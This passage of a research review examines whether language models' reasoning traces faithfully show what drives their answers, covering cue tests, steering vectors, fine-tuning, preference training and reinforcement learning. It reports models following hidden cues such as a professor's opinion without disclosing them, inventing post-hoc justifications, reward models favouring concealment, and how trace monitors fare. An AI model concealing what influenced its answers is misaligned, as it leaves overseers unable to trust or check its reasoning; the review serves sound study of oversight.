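Their measure is stricter than the usual cue test. A trace that notes the user's politics and then argues the matching side does not count unless it states an intention to tailor the answer. They count this among the answers that follow the cue, and call the result the verbalized commitment rate (VCR). With the cue-following rate (CFR), it gives the share of all cued cases in which the model followed the cue without recording the decision:

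$$\mathrm{UAR} = \mathrm{CFR} \times (1 - \mathrm{VCR})$$

They included only cases where the same model took no firm side without the cue, to limit how many answers would have matched the cue anyway.

In all 15 models, VCR was higher when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool return, and higher for summaries than for raw material. The VCR gap between user message and tool return ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Some models also followed tool cues less often, so the gap in unrecorded cue-following (UAR) was smaller, at 0.03 to 0.21, but it had the same direction in every model. The raw material's lower VCR isn't fully explained by its being harder to read. In 11 models that also rated each cue's clarity, VCR was still 0.13 to 0.14 higher for summaries at equal clarity.

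Gema and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One version told the model to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in UAR between tool returns and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models showed the desired improvement, mentioning more of the tool cues they followed or following fewer of them. Another version warned the model that a monitoring system would review its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had worried that knowing this might make traces less informative, but the warning had only small and inconsistent effects.

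More reasoning also didn't remove the gap. At every effort setting, models still recorded their decisions more often for cues in the user's message than for other cues. Higher effort reduced UAR in every condition on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

The gap affects oversight. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, monitored the conversations by estimating how much each answer had been tailored. Seeing the trace as well as the answer helped it slightly when the cue was in the user's message but made no detectable difference when the cue was in a tool return. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited from the trace in both cases but was less accurate overall.

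Gema and colleagues can't say why the position matters. Training may have taught models to treat tool returns differently, or models may describe them in words that the judge doesn't detect. The task also requires little serial reasoning, so the models may not have needed to write the decision down. Anyone who compares two training methods with a cue test needs to deliver the cue the same way to both. Otherwise, a gap as large as 0.77 could come entirely from where the cue appeared.

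### Steering a model into reasoning

Zhang and Viteri's vectors, described earlier, made models write reasoning steps as if someone had asked for them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had the more ambitious goal of making a base model reason like a model trained to do so, without changing the base model's weights.

The researchers first used the trained model's activations to sort sentences from its traces into 5 to 15 categories, which correspond to operations such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they then optimised a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the base model more likely to predict the trained model's next token. Finally, they ran the two models together as a hybrid, which wrote any token that both models predicted. When the predictions differed, the hybrid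 used the trained model's activations to determine the category, added that category's vector to the base model's activations, and wrote the token the base model then chose.

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on maths problems. For example, if a base model solved 40% of a set and the trained model solved 80%, the hybrid would solve about 70%. The vectors were active on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, the hybrids recovered 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

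In the hybrid, the trained model decides when to steer and in which direction, so the base model isn't reasoning on its own. Base models may also lack part of the mechanism needed for reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. The vector caused backtracking in the fine-tuned reasoning model but not in the base model. Training seems to have given an existing representation a new use. Sinii and colleagues point to earlier work in which steering vectors trained directly on a task matched fully fine-tuned models, so the vectors themselves can provide much of what training adds.

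No one appears to have tested whether such steering produces faithful traces. Venhoff and colleagues compared the hybrids by accuracy, which a vector could raise in two ways. It could lead the base model to write a useful step that later tokens depend on, or it could improve the computation in the activations so that the answer depends little on the written step. An early-answering test would help distinguish these, as would removing the vectors after a step and checking whether the model still uses that step. A cue test would show whether a steered base model discloses its use of the cue more often than the same model does when prompted instead.

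Steering can also change how a trace reads. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found vectors that make distilled models backtrack more or less often and express more or less uncertainty. If a steered trace contains more phrases such as "wait, let me check", readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model became less certain or only wrote as if it had.

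### Steering an answer or a single step

Some experiments steer the answer and then examine how the trace changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that probes could often predict instruction-tuned models' answers from their activations before the trace began. Adding a vector along the probe's direction changed more than half of the answers, and the models then made up reasoning to support the new ones. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three families of models. In that paper, the vector represented whether an option was correct, which the model encoded just after reading each option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on maths questions that required step-by-step work.

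In these experiments the vector acts as a cue that appears nowhere in the text, so we shouldn't expect the model to name it in the trace, just as we wouldn't expect Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers to mention position. The results show that a leaning formed before the trace can determine what the model argues in it. The trace may still have had an effect, because the vector could have changed the answer partly by changing the steps, as in the invented trace about a separate delivery of apples.

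Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, steered a model's use of a single written step. They began by measuring how much each step affects the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed:

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{intact}}| + |\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

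Each term is the difference made by using the original step instead of its altered version in one of the two settings. On a set of competition maths problems, more than 30% of the steps that the large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps.

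Suppose someone changes a line in the apples trace to "3 + 6 = 10" and the model still answers 9. If adding the vector to the activations of that line makes it answer 10, the model has started to use the line. Zhao and colleagues report that steering can have this effect, and that subtracting the vector can make a model ignore a false step it would have followed. They also report that a vector made from one set of problems works on others. The effect of subtracting the vector is more convincing, because almost any disruption can make a right answer wrong but disruption rarely corrects a wrong answer.

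This is the best evidence that an edit can change reliance while the weights stay fixed, but it concerns one step at a time. Greater reliance isn't always desirable. In these tests, the model that relied more on its trace was also the one that an error in the trace could mislead.

### Steering towards disclosure

Researchers can also use steering to try to make a model's trace include what influenced the model. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models that partly separated faithful traces from unfaithful ones. Steering along these directions recovered up to 46% of the unfaithful traces, with side effects below 5%.

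Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with one of four cues pointing to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how the grader worked, or an improper insider tip. They built vectors in four ways. The simplest took the difference in average activations between traces that mentioned the cue and traces that didn't. Another used stock sentences instead of real traces. The most general optimised the vector towards a sentence about considering the hints in the problem that named no particular cue. They added the vector at every token during generation.

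They report the net change in the share of traces that mention the cue, because steering can remove mentions as well as add them. The 46% figure isn't comparable, since Occhipinti and colleagues counted recoveries only among traces that were initially unfaithful. Suppose 50 of 100 traces mentioned the cue before steering. If steering added a mention to 46% of the other 50 (23 traces) and removed it from 4% of the first 50 (2 traces), the net gain would be 21 points.

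Steering made almost no difference for Gemma 3 4B, and its effect on Qwen was small and depended on the cue. Only Gemma 3 12B improved reliably. When the cue was the professor's opinion, mentions of it rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 10 on a set of varied reasoning tasks, and by 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, steering added a mention to 22% of the traces and removed one from 16%.

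Where steering worked, the method used to build the vector made little difference. On MMLU the four methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points, and vectors made from one cue or dataset worked about as well on others. The strength of the effect depended on the questions being tested, not on how well a probe could detect mentions across the four cues, which fits the earlier evidence that probing and steering are different things. Steering could also lower accuracy. The largest drop in the study, 7 points, came on MMLU with Gemma 3 12B, where disclosure improved most.

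A vector that increases mentions of a cue might do so by drawing attention to it, which could also make the model follow it more often. Suppose that 100 questions come with the professor's remark. Before steering, the model follows the remark on 40 of them and discloses it on 20 of those 40. After steering, it follows the remark on 80 and discloses it on 60 of those 80. The remark now misleads the model twice as often, and 20 answers still follow it without disclosing it. A study that counted only mentions would record an improvement, because disclosure rose from 50% to 75%.

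Nguyen and colleagues therefore checked how often the model chose the suggested option. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the rate was 71% before steering and 70% after. The share of those answers whose traces left out the cue, which they call hidden cue use, fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU, the model chose the suggested option 32% of the time before steering and 35% after, while hidden cue use fell from 31% to 5%. Undisclosed cases on MMLU thus fell from about 10 per 100 questions to about 2. Greater suggestibility alone doesn't explain the extra mentions.

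But their figures imply that mentions rose just as much where the model had not followed the cue. On MMLU, traces that ended in the suggested option mentioned the cue 69% of the time before steering and 95% after. For the other traces, the rates work out at about 59% and 86%. The vector seems to make Gemma 3 12B more likely to mention a hint whether or not the hint changed its answer. Mentioning a hint that didn't change the answer can be honest, for instance if the trace considers the professor's opinion and rejects it. An overseer would learn that the hint was there, but would still have to work out whether it had affected the answer.

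How far the method extends is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models from two families, none larger than 12 billion parameters, so it is impossible to tell whether size made the difference. They also steered different layers in different settings, so the differences between datasets may be partly due to the choice of layer. A single language model judged every trace, and its judgments were not checked against those of human readers.

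## Fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences

Prompting and steering leave a model's weights alone, but fine-tuning changes them. A model that learns to reproduce worked solutions may learn to use the steps in them, or it may only learn to write them. The training objective allows either. For a question $q$, a trace with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an answer $a$, supervised fine-tuning minimises

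$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(x_k \mid q, x_{<k}) \;-\; \log p(a \mid q, x)$$

The sum falls as the model gets better at writing the trace. The last term falls as the model gets better at predicting the answer given both the question and the trace, regardless of which one it gets the answer from.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how fine-tuning affects a model's reliance on its reasoning trace. Bao and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning weakens the trace's effect on the answer. In 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models depended on their traces far more than the other models they tested.

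### Four causal structures

Bao and colleagues tested whether changing the trace, and separately the instruction, significantly changed accuracy. The two results together place each model and task in one of four structures:

| Structure | Does the trace affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
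| Common cause | No | Yes | The trace explains an answer the model already favours |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes from the question alone, or from chance |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's contrasting results on GSM8K (a causal chain) and six-digit additions (a common cause) make sense given how well it did without a trace. On GSM8K, it got 30.0% right without a trace and 74.8% with one. On the additions, it got 96.2% right without a trace and only 67.4% with one. In 64.8% of the additions, the written steps were wrong but the answer was right, so those steps can't have produced the answer. None of the 200 GSM8K solutions checked by hand had this mismatch.

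Across four chat models and six tasks, only 4 of the 24 model-task combinations were causal chains, and 10 were full connections. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not have more causal chains.

Worked examples in the prompt seemed to help. With two examples, the trace's average effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 0.208 to 0.251, and the instruction's direct effect fell from 0.122 to 0.059. The rise in the trace's effect is convincing, because it was clear on two logic tests where accuracy barely changed. The fall in the instruction's direct effect came entirely from addition, where accuracy also fell. On the other five tasks, the direct effect rose slightly, from an average of 0.037 to 0.046.

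### One model before and after fine-tuning

The finding about fine-tuning is based on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the base model fine-tuned on examples of following instructions, and that fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Bao and colleagues gave all three models the same four worked examples because the base model can't follow instructions reliably.

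The trace's average effect was 0.204 in the base model, 0.179 after instruction tuning and 0.138 after DPO. The instruction's direct effect rose from 0.111 to 0.156 after instruction tuning, then fell to 0.066 after DPO. DPO therefore weakened both effects, including the direct one, which Bao and colleagues regard as spurious.

The accuracies behind these averages are more revealing:

| Task | Trace given to the model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO |
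|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Its own | 43.4% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| | Corrupted | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| | Correct | 100% | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| Three-digit multiplication | Its own | 17.6% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| | Corrupted | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| | Correct | 32.8% | 18.6% | 5.8% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | Its own | 51.0% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| | Corrupted | 34.7% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| | Correct | 85.5% | 75.5% | 54.8% |

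Corrupting a trace can lower accuracy only on problems the model was getting right. On multiplication, the effect of corruption shrank from 17.6 points to 0.6 mainly because the DPO model had answered only five of 500 problems correctly. On ProofWriter, which has three answer options, both fine-tuned models scored close to chance, so corruption again could have little effect. On GSM8K, all three versions could solve a fair share of the problems, and corruption made nearly all of their right answers wrong.

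The rows for correct traces are better evidence for Bao and colleagues' claim. Given a correct proof, the base model picked the right option 85.5% of the time and the DPO model only 54.8%. Low starting accuracy can't explain that gap, although a general loss of ability might. But the base model wasn't an ideal reasoner either. When the prompt also suggested a wrong answer, its accuracy with the correct proof fell from 85.5% to 13.8%, while the DPO model's fell from 54.8% to 34.8%.

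Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tried to correct for accuracy by dividing each effect by the largest effect possible:

$$\text{R-ATE} = \frac{\mathrm{ATE}}{\text{largest possible ATE}}$$

A model that loses all its right answers now scores 100%, however few it had. On the same three versions of Mistral, the trace's average effect was 39.9%, 32.4% and 30.1%, a proportionally smaller decline than before. The instruction's average direct effect was 36.9%, 39.4% and 19.7%, from which the paper concludes that DPO suppresses spurious influences. However, the base model had solved one of 500 addition problems, and losing that one counted as an effect of 100%. The DPO model had solved none and scored 0%. Without addition, the instruction's average direct effect is about 24%, 27% and 24%, so the apparent benefit of DPO disappears.

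### Distilled models and their first answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared eight models: three instruction-tuned chat models, two with further reinforcement learning for reasoning (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B), and three distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The multiple-choice questions came from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, MuSR (story puzzles), the LSAT (a law school admission exam) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Most were the kind of question on which reasoning traces usually help little.

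Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model for an answer before the first step of the trace and again after each step. The distilled models' final answer differed from their first in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the chat models and 24% for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The chat models' confidence in their final answer stayed mostly flat throughout the trace, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. The researchers interpret this late rise as a sign that the model needed the whole trace.

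The accuracies without a trace suggest another reading. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% without a trace, about what random guessing would score, and 86% with one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model built on the same base model, scored 87% without a trace. A model that guesses its first answer at random from five options will change it 80% of the time, whatever the trace contains.

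Distillation is unlikely to have erased the model's common sense, since the same distilled model scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension both with and without a trace. More probably, it had learned from examples in which reasoning always came first, and it couldn't answer some kinds of question sensibly when forced to skip the reasoning. Its answers would then depend on having a trace, but perhaps less on what the trace contains. The late jump in confidence fits this explanation too, since the last step of a trace often states the answer and the model need only copy it. Giving the model a trace with an altered step, or one from a different question, would help show whether its answers depend on the trace's content or only on having a trace.

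### Cues in distilled models

The same study included tests with two kinds of cue, a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer hidden in metadata. In one question, about where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, the professor favours "train station" over "bookstore". Suppose a model writes that travellers want something to read and that stations have newsstands, then answers "train station". The cue may have shaped the answer through a trace that never mentions it, as with the invented separate delivery of apples.

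The rising confidence that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found in some distilled models is consistent with this. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence rose in much the same way whether or not the trace acknowledged the cue. But that model scored 20% on CommonsenseQA without a trace, so its confidence in any final answer had to start low. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that the steps produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment is better evidence, because a trace written with a hint present still swayed the model after they removed the hint.

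QwQ-32B's confidence, by contrast, was high from the start and stayed high even when the trace attributed the answer to the cue, so the cue may have determined the answer before the reasoning began. The flat curve doesn't quite prove this, because confidence near its maximum can't rise further, and a trace that argued for a different answer might still have lowered it.

The disclosure scores differ between models even more than the curves do. They give the share of cue-driven changes for which the trace named the cue as a reason, with a correction for random changes:

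| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CommonsenseQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 43% | 41% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 41% | 72% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34% | 51% | 7% | 0% |

Models trained to imitate R1's traces disclosed the professor's opinion far more often than comparable chat models did. They may have copied the habit from R1, which discloses hints fairly often itself. If so, the smaller model copied it only for some hints, since it credited the professor in up to half of cases but almost never credited the metadata. The comparison with chat models is imperfect because each model has its own set of changed answers, and because the researchers took a chat model's trace from its visible reply but a reasoning model's from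 the separate text before the reply.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer two explanations for the distilled models' greater reliance. The first is that these models had no preference training. The second is that learning from R1's step-by-step procedures may have taught them to apply procedures to more kinds of question. The first explanation fits the figures on reliance but not those on disclosure, because QwQ-32B, which the researchers say did have preference training, disclosed cues at least as often as the distilled models in most of the tests.

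The distilled models may rely on the trace because they start out uncertain, rather than because of distillation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, their uncertainty about CommonsenseQA before the trace averaged 0.59, compared with 0.14 for the chat models and 0.13 for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The pattern held on the other datasets except StrategyQA, where the models trained with reinforcement learning were the least certain. But distillation could also create the reliance by making models uncertain, since a model that no longer settles on an answer before writing the trace would probably get its answer from the trace.

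### Training on answers without steps

Much commercial fine-tuning teaches a task without any reasoning. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions and GSM8K. The training data contained only questions and answers, except for GSM8K, where answers alone hadn't raised accuracy. They then asked each model for a trace and cut it short, replaced its later steps with filler, or paraphrased them.

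Training on the common-sense questions or on MedQA made Llama's traces less faithful by these tests. After training, its answer partway through a trace more often matched its final answer. This held at three settings for how many parameters the training could change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed. Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a task, but GPT-4's answers had depended little on its traces even before fine-tuning, so that dependence could not fall much further.

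One example shows what happened to some of Llama's traces after fine-tuning. Asked about a man with a painful eye, the original model wrote six steps of analysis. The fine-tuned model wrote that he had pain or blurry vision and that this was a serious condition, then repeated itself step after step. Its trace has almost no content for an answer to depend on. The original trace was not a good example of faithfulness either, because its reasoning supported herpes simplex (option C) but the model answered herpes zoster (option D).

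In the paraphrasing test, rewording the steps changed the fine-tuned Llama's answer more often, on average, than before fine-tuning. Lobo and colleagues count this as another loss of faithfulness, but if the model had only stopped using its trace, rewording should have changed its answers less often. Its answers may instead have become less stable. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports the opposite effect from a similar treatment, in which training the same model on bare answers raised its early-answering score on a logic test. How answer-only training affects reliance on the trace therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

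### What preference training rewards

Ferreira and colleagues tested their argument about forbidden cues on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One task was the maths problem with a forbidden solution in the prompt. In the other, the model had to choose a pronoun for a person without relying on stereotypes about their profession. For each training question they sampled ten responses, had a reward model rank them, and used the best and worst as a pair for DPO. The loss for a pair is

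$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid q)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move. Each $y$ is a whole response, trace and answer together. If the preferred response conceals its use of the solution, training makes the concealment more likely along with everything else in it.

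Llama was already using the solution before this training. Having it in the prompt raised accuracy by 18.1 points, while the share of traces that acknowledged it differed by only 1.6 points. The first test isolated the reward model's effect by leaving the weights unchanged and using the reward model to select the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose even more when the solution was missing from the prompt, so here the reward model was mostly selecting correct answers rather than rewarding unacknowledged use of the solution. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence that the reward model favors unacknowledged use of a cue. The profession's effect on the share of stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

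After DPO, the forbidden information had a larger effect in seven of eight comparisons, while acknowledgement either did not rise to match or fell. This supports the claim that preference training can lower disclosure, at least when the prompt forbids the cue. The cause is the reward model's preferences, which different data could change. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a similar effect on a different property, whether models silently depart from the task they were given. With safety data removed, fine-tuning on examples increased its measure of such departures by 8.7 percentage points, and DPO increased it by a further 11.5. The paper attributes the pressure to depart from the task to the reward data and reward model, and expects other algorithms trained on the same signal to have the same effect.

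### A model's own traces and a teacher's

Fine-tuning a student model on its own traces might damage faithfulness less than fine-tuning it on a teacher's, because the student produced those traces itself. An experiment could test this by training one copy of a base model on its own traces and another copy on a teacher's, then testing both for reliance and disclosure.

Recent work comes close to that design but studies which traces are best for training. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) edits a student model's own drafts before training on them, and treats the traces purely as training material. *TraceForge* (2026) studies whether traces written in the style of the student's model family are better training data than the teacher's originals. Training a model on its own traces also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In STaR, an early method of this kind from 2022, a model that failed a problem was shown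 the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, so training on those texts meant training on rationalisations. The responses that Ferreira and colleagues used for DPO also came from the model itself.

Three papers together suggest that fine-tuning a student model on reasoning traces changes more than the wording it produces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on traces from a distilled Qwen model and found that the student's attention became more concentrated on the same sentences as its teacher's. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which fine-tuning and distillation produced a group of new attention heads that contribute to reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) fine-tuned one small base model on solutions with their traces and on solutions without them,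 and reports greater "reasoning faithfulness" with the traces. These findings don't show that the student relies on its traces, because a model can attend to a sentence without its answer depending on it.

Other results show how much a student can gain from distillation without using the steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues in which distillation still helped when they shuffled the words of the explanations, cut them down to a few key tokens, or put them after the answer. In the last case the student can't have used the explanation to reach its answer, so the benefit must have come from how training changed its weights. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models also inherit patterns from the teacher, such as how often it checks a result or backtracks. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning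 Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that students can copy long stretches of unnecessary reasoning. Inherited steps that do nothing would lower any score that measures the share of steps an answer needs.

### Different training under one name

Bao and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral had learned to follow instructions in general, Lobo and colleagues' Llama had mostly learned to give answers without reasoning, and the distilled models had learned from long traces that always came before the answer. All three were trained by supervised fine-tuning with the same kind of loss, but only the distilled models got regular practice at answering from a long trace, so the three kinds of training probably affect reliance on the trace differently. The claim that all later training weakens the link between trace and answer is therefore probably false, even if preference training sometimes weakens it.

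Differences in training can't explain the whole conflict, because two studies disagree about the same pair of models. Fu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model showed a causal chain on three of six maths and logic tasks, and altering the written reasoning significantly affected both models on all six. They conclude that distillation improves causal structure no more than ordinary instruction tuning does. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that removing the reasoning trace reduced the distilled model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to chance but did not reduce the instruction-tuned model's accuracy.

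Lewis-Lim and colleagues removed the trace to see whether a model can do without it, while Fu and colleagues altered it to see whether a model follows what it reads. A chat model can answer correctly without a trace and still be misled by an altered one. Fu and colleagues also corrupted only one of a distilled model's two texts at a time, either its private reasoning or its visible explanation, so the model could often recover the answer from the uncorrupted one. Their count of causal chains is also coarse. Multiplication was disqualified for the distilled model because a misleading suggestion made it lose 2.3% of its right answers on that task. Averaged over all six tasks, such suggestions affected the distilled model about half as much as the chat model (2.5% against 5.3%), even though the two models had equal counts.

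Preference training is the hardest of these causes to isolate. The chat models in these comparisons had it and the distilled models didn't, but the two groups also learned from different examples and wrote traces of very different lengths. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from preference training by testing one distilled model before and after it, removing the trace in some tests and altering it in others.

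## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

Fine-tuning trains a model on the words it should write, whereas in outcome-based reinforcement learning the model has to find by trial and error which traces lead to right answers. If the private-workspace argument is right, this should make the model rely more on its trace and disclose more in it.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models. Fewer studies follow one model through its training, but they provide stronger evidence because only the training changes between measurements.

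### Reasoning models and ordinary chat models

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* uses cue tests to compare three reasoning models with ordinary chat models. Every model wrote a trace before answering questions from MMLU. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Chua and Evans's judge counted it as disclosed only if the trace made clear that the opinion had influenced the answer, not if the trace merely repeated it.

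| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best chat model for that cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours an option | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marks the right option in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument supports an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The conversation shows an answer the model never gave | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
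| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models have a large advantage on the first three cues and little or no advantage on the last two. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate ranges from 59% to almost zero across the cues, so no single number describes it well.

The DeepSeek pair comes closest to a controlled comparison, because R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. V3 disclosed the professor's opinion 7% of the time. Outcome-based training is only one of the differences between them, though, because R1 was also fine-tuned on long traces and received some rewards that depended on the trace. The other pairs are less closely matched. QwQ-32B-Preview was compared with a 72-billion-parameter chat model, more than twice its size, and Google has not said whether its two Gemini models share a base model.

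Chua and Evans suspect that much of the gap comes from how the chat models were trained. They had GPT-4o score, as a reward model might, responses in which a model had followed a cue and either admitted it or not. GPT-4o strongly favored the responses that hid the cue. In their illustration, a response that openly deferred to the professor scored 0, and one that invented a reason for the same wrong answer scored 9. GPT-4o with a scoring prompt only approximates the reward models that companies use, and it may have marked the honest responses down more for visible wavering than for the admission itself. But if Chua and Evans are right, the main effect of outcome-based training may have been that the reasoning models avoided a kind of training that suppresses disclosure.

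### One model, three disclosure rates

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), who cites these figures in *Lie to Me*, tested R1 with the same six categories of hint and measured a disclosure rate of 74.8%. He gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the version of R1 behind the commercial service he used may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of admissions.

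R1 has scored 39%, 59% and 75% in three studies. Differences in training can't explain this 36-point range unless the provider updated the model without announcing it. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two models from different studies is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of training.

Young avoids that problem by giving 12 open-weight models the same questions, hints and judge. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size predicted disclosure poorly, and Young concludes that training method and model family predict it better. But his table lists reinforcement learning in the training of all 12 models, and as the only method for both the highest and the lowest. Knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning therefore barely helps to predict how much a model will disclose.

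The models also differed in how often they followed the hints. R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 disclosed their use of hints at nearly the same rate (74.8% and 73.1%), but the hints changed R1's answer about twice as often (41.2% of the time against 20.2%). As a result, R1 used a hint without disclosing it on roughly 10 of every 100 hinted questions, and MiniMax on roughly 5.

### Removing steps from finished models

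These cue tests concern disclosure. For reliance, the most striking claim comes from Basu and Chakraborty, who applied their step-removal test to 16 models and concluded that training with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of genuine dependence on the steps. OpenAI's o4-mini stood out. On five of six tasks, removing a sentence changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time. A selection of their results:

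| Model | How the study classifies it | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Trained with RL | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Trained with RL | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinks at length, no RL | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinks at length, no RL | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
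| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |

The classification is unsound. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a distilled model that learned from R1's traces through supervised fine-tuning. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI has not said whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified it by its behaviour. That is circular, because the training was supposed to explain the behaviour. They also count GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, although Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning. If it is moved to the other group, the two groups are no longer cleanly separated.

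The figures for o4-mini have a more serious problem. The sufficiency probe showed the model the film review again, with one sentence of reasoning, and asked whether the review was positive or negative. o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would have matched it half the time. It is much more likely that most of the probes returned no readable answer than that o4-mini reversed its judgement on nearly every review, even though the prompt included the review. An empty reply differs from the original answer, so it would both lower sufficiency and raise necessity. Just shuffling the sentences also changed the answer 91% of the time, which fits this explanation.

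OpenAI's interface does not return o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty could remove sentences only from the visible response, which is not a reasoning trace in the sense used here. The model could also generate new hidden reasoning before answering each probe.

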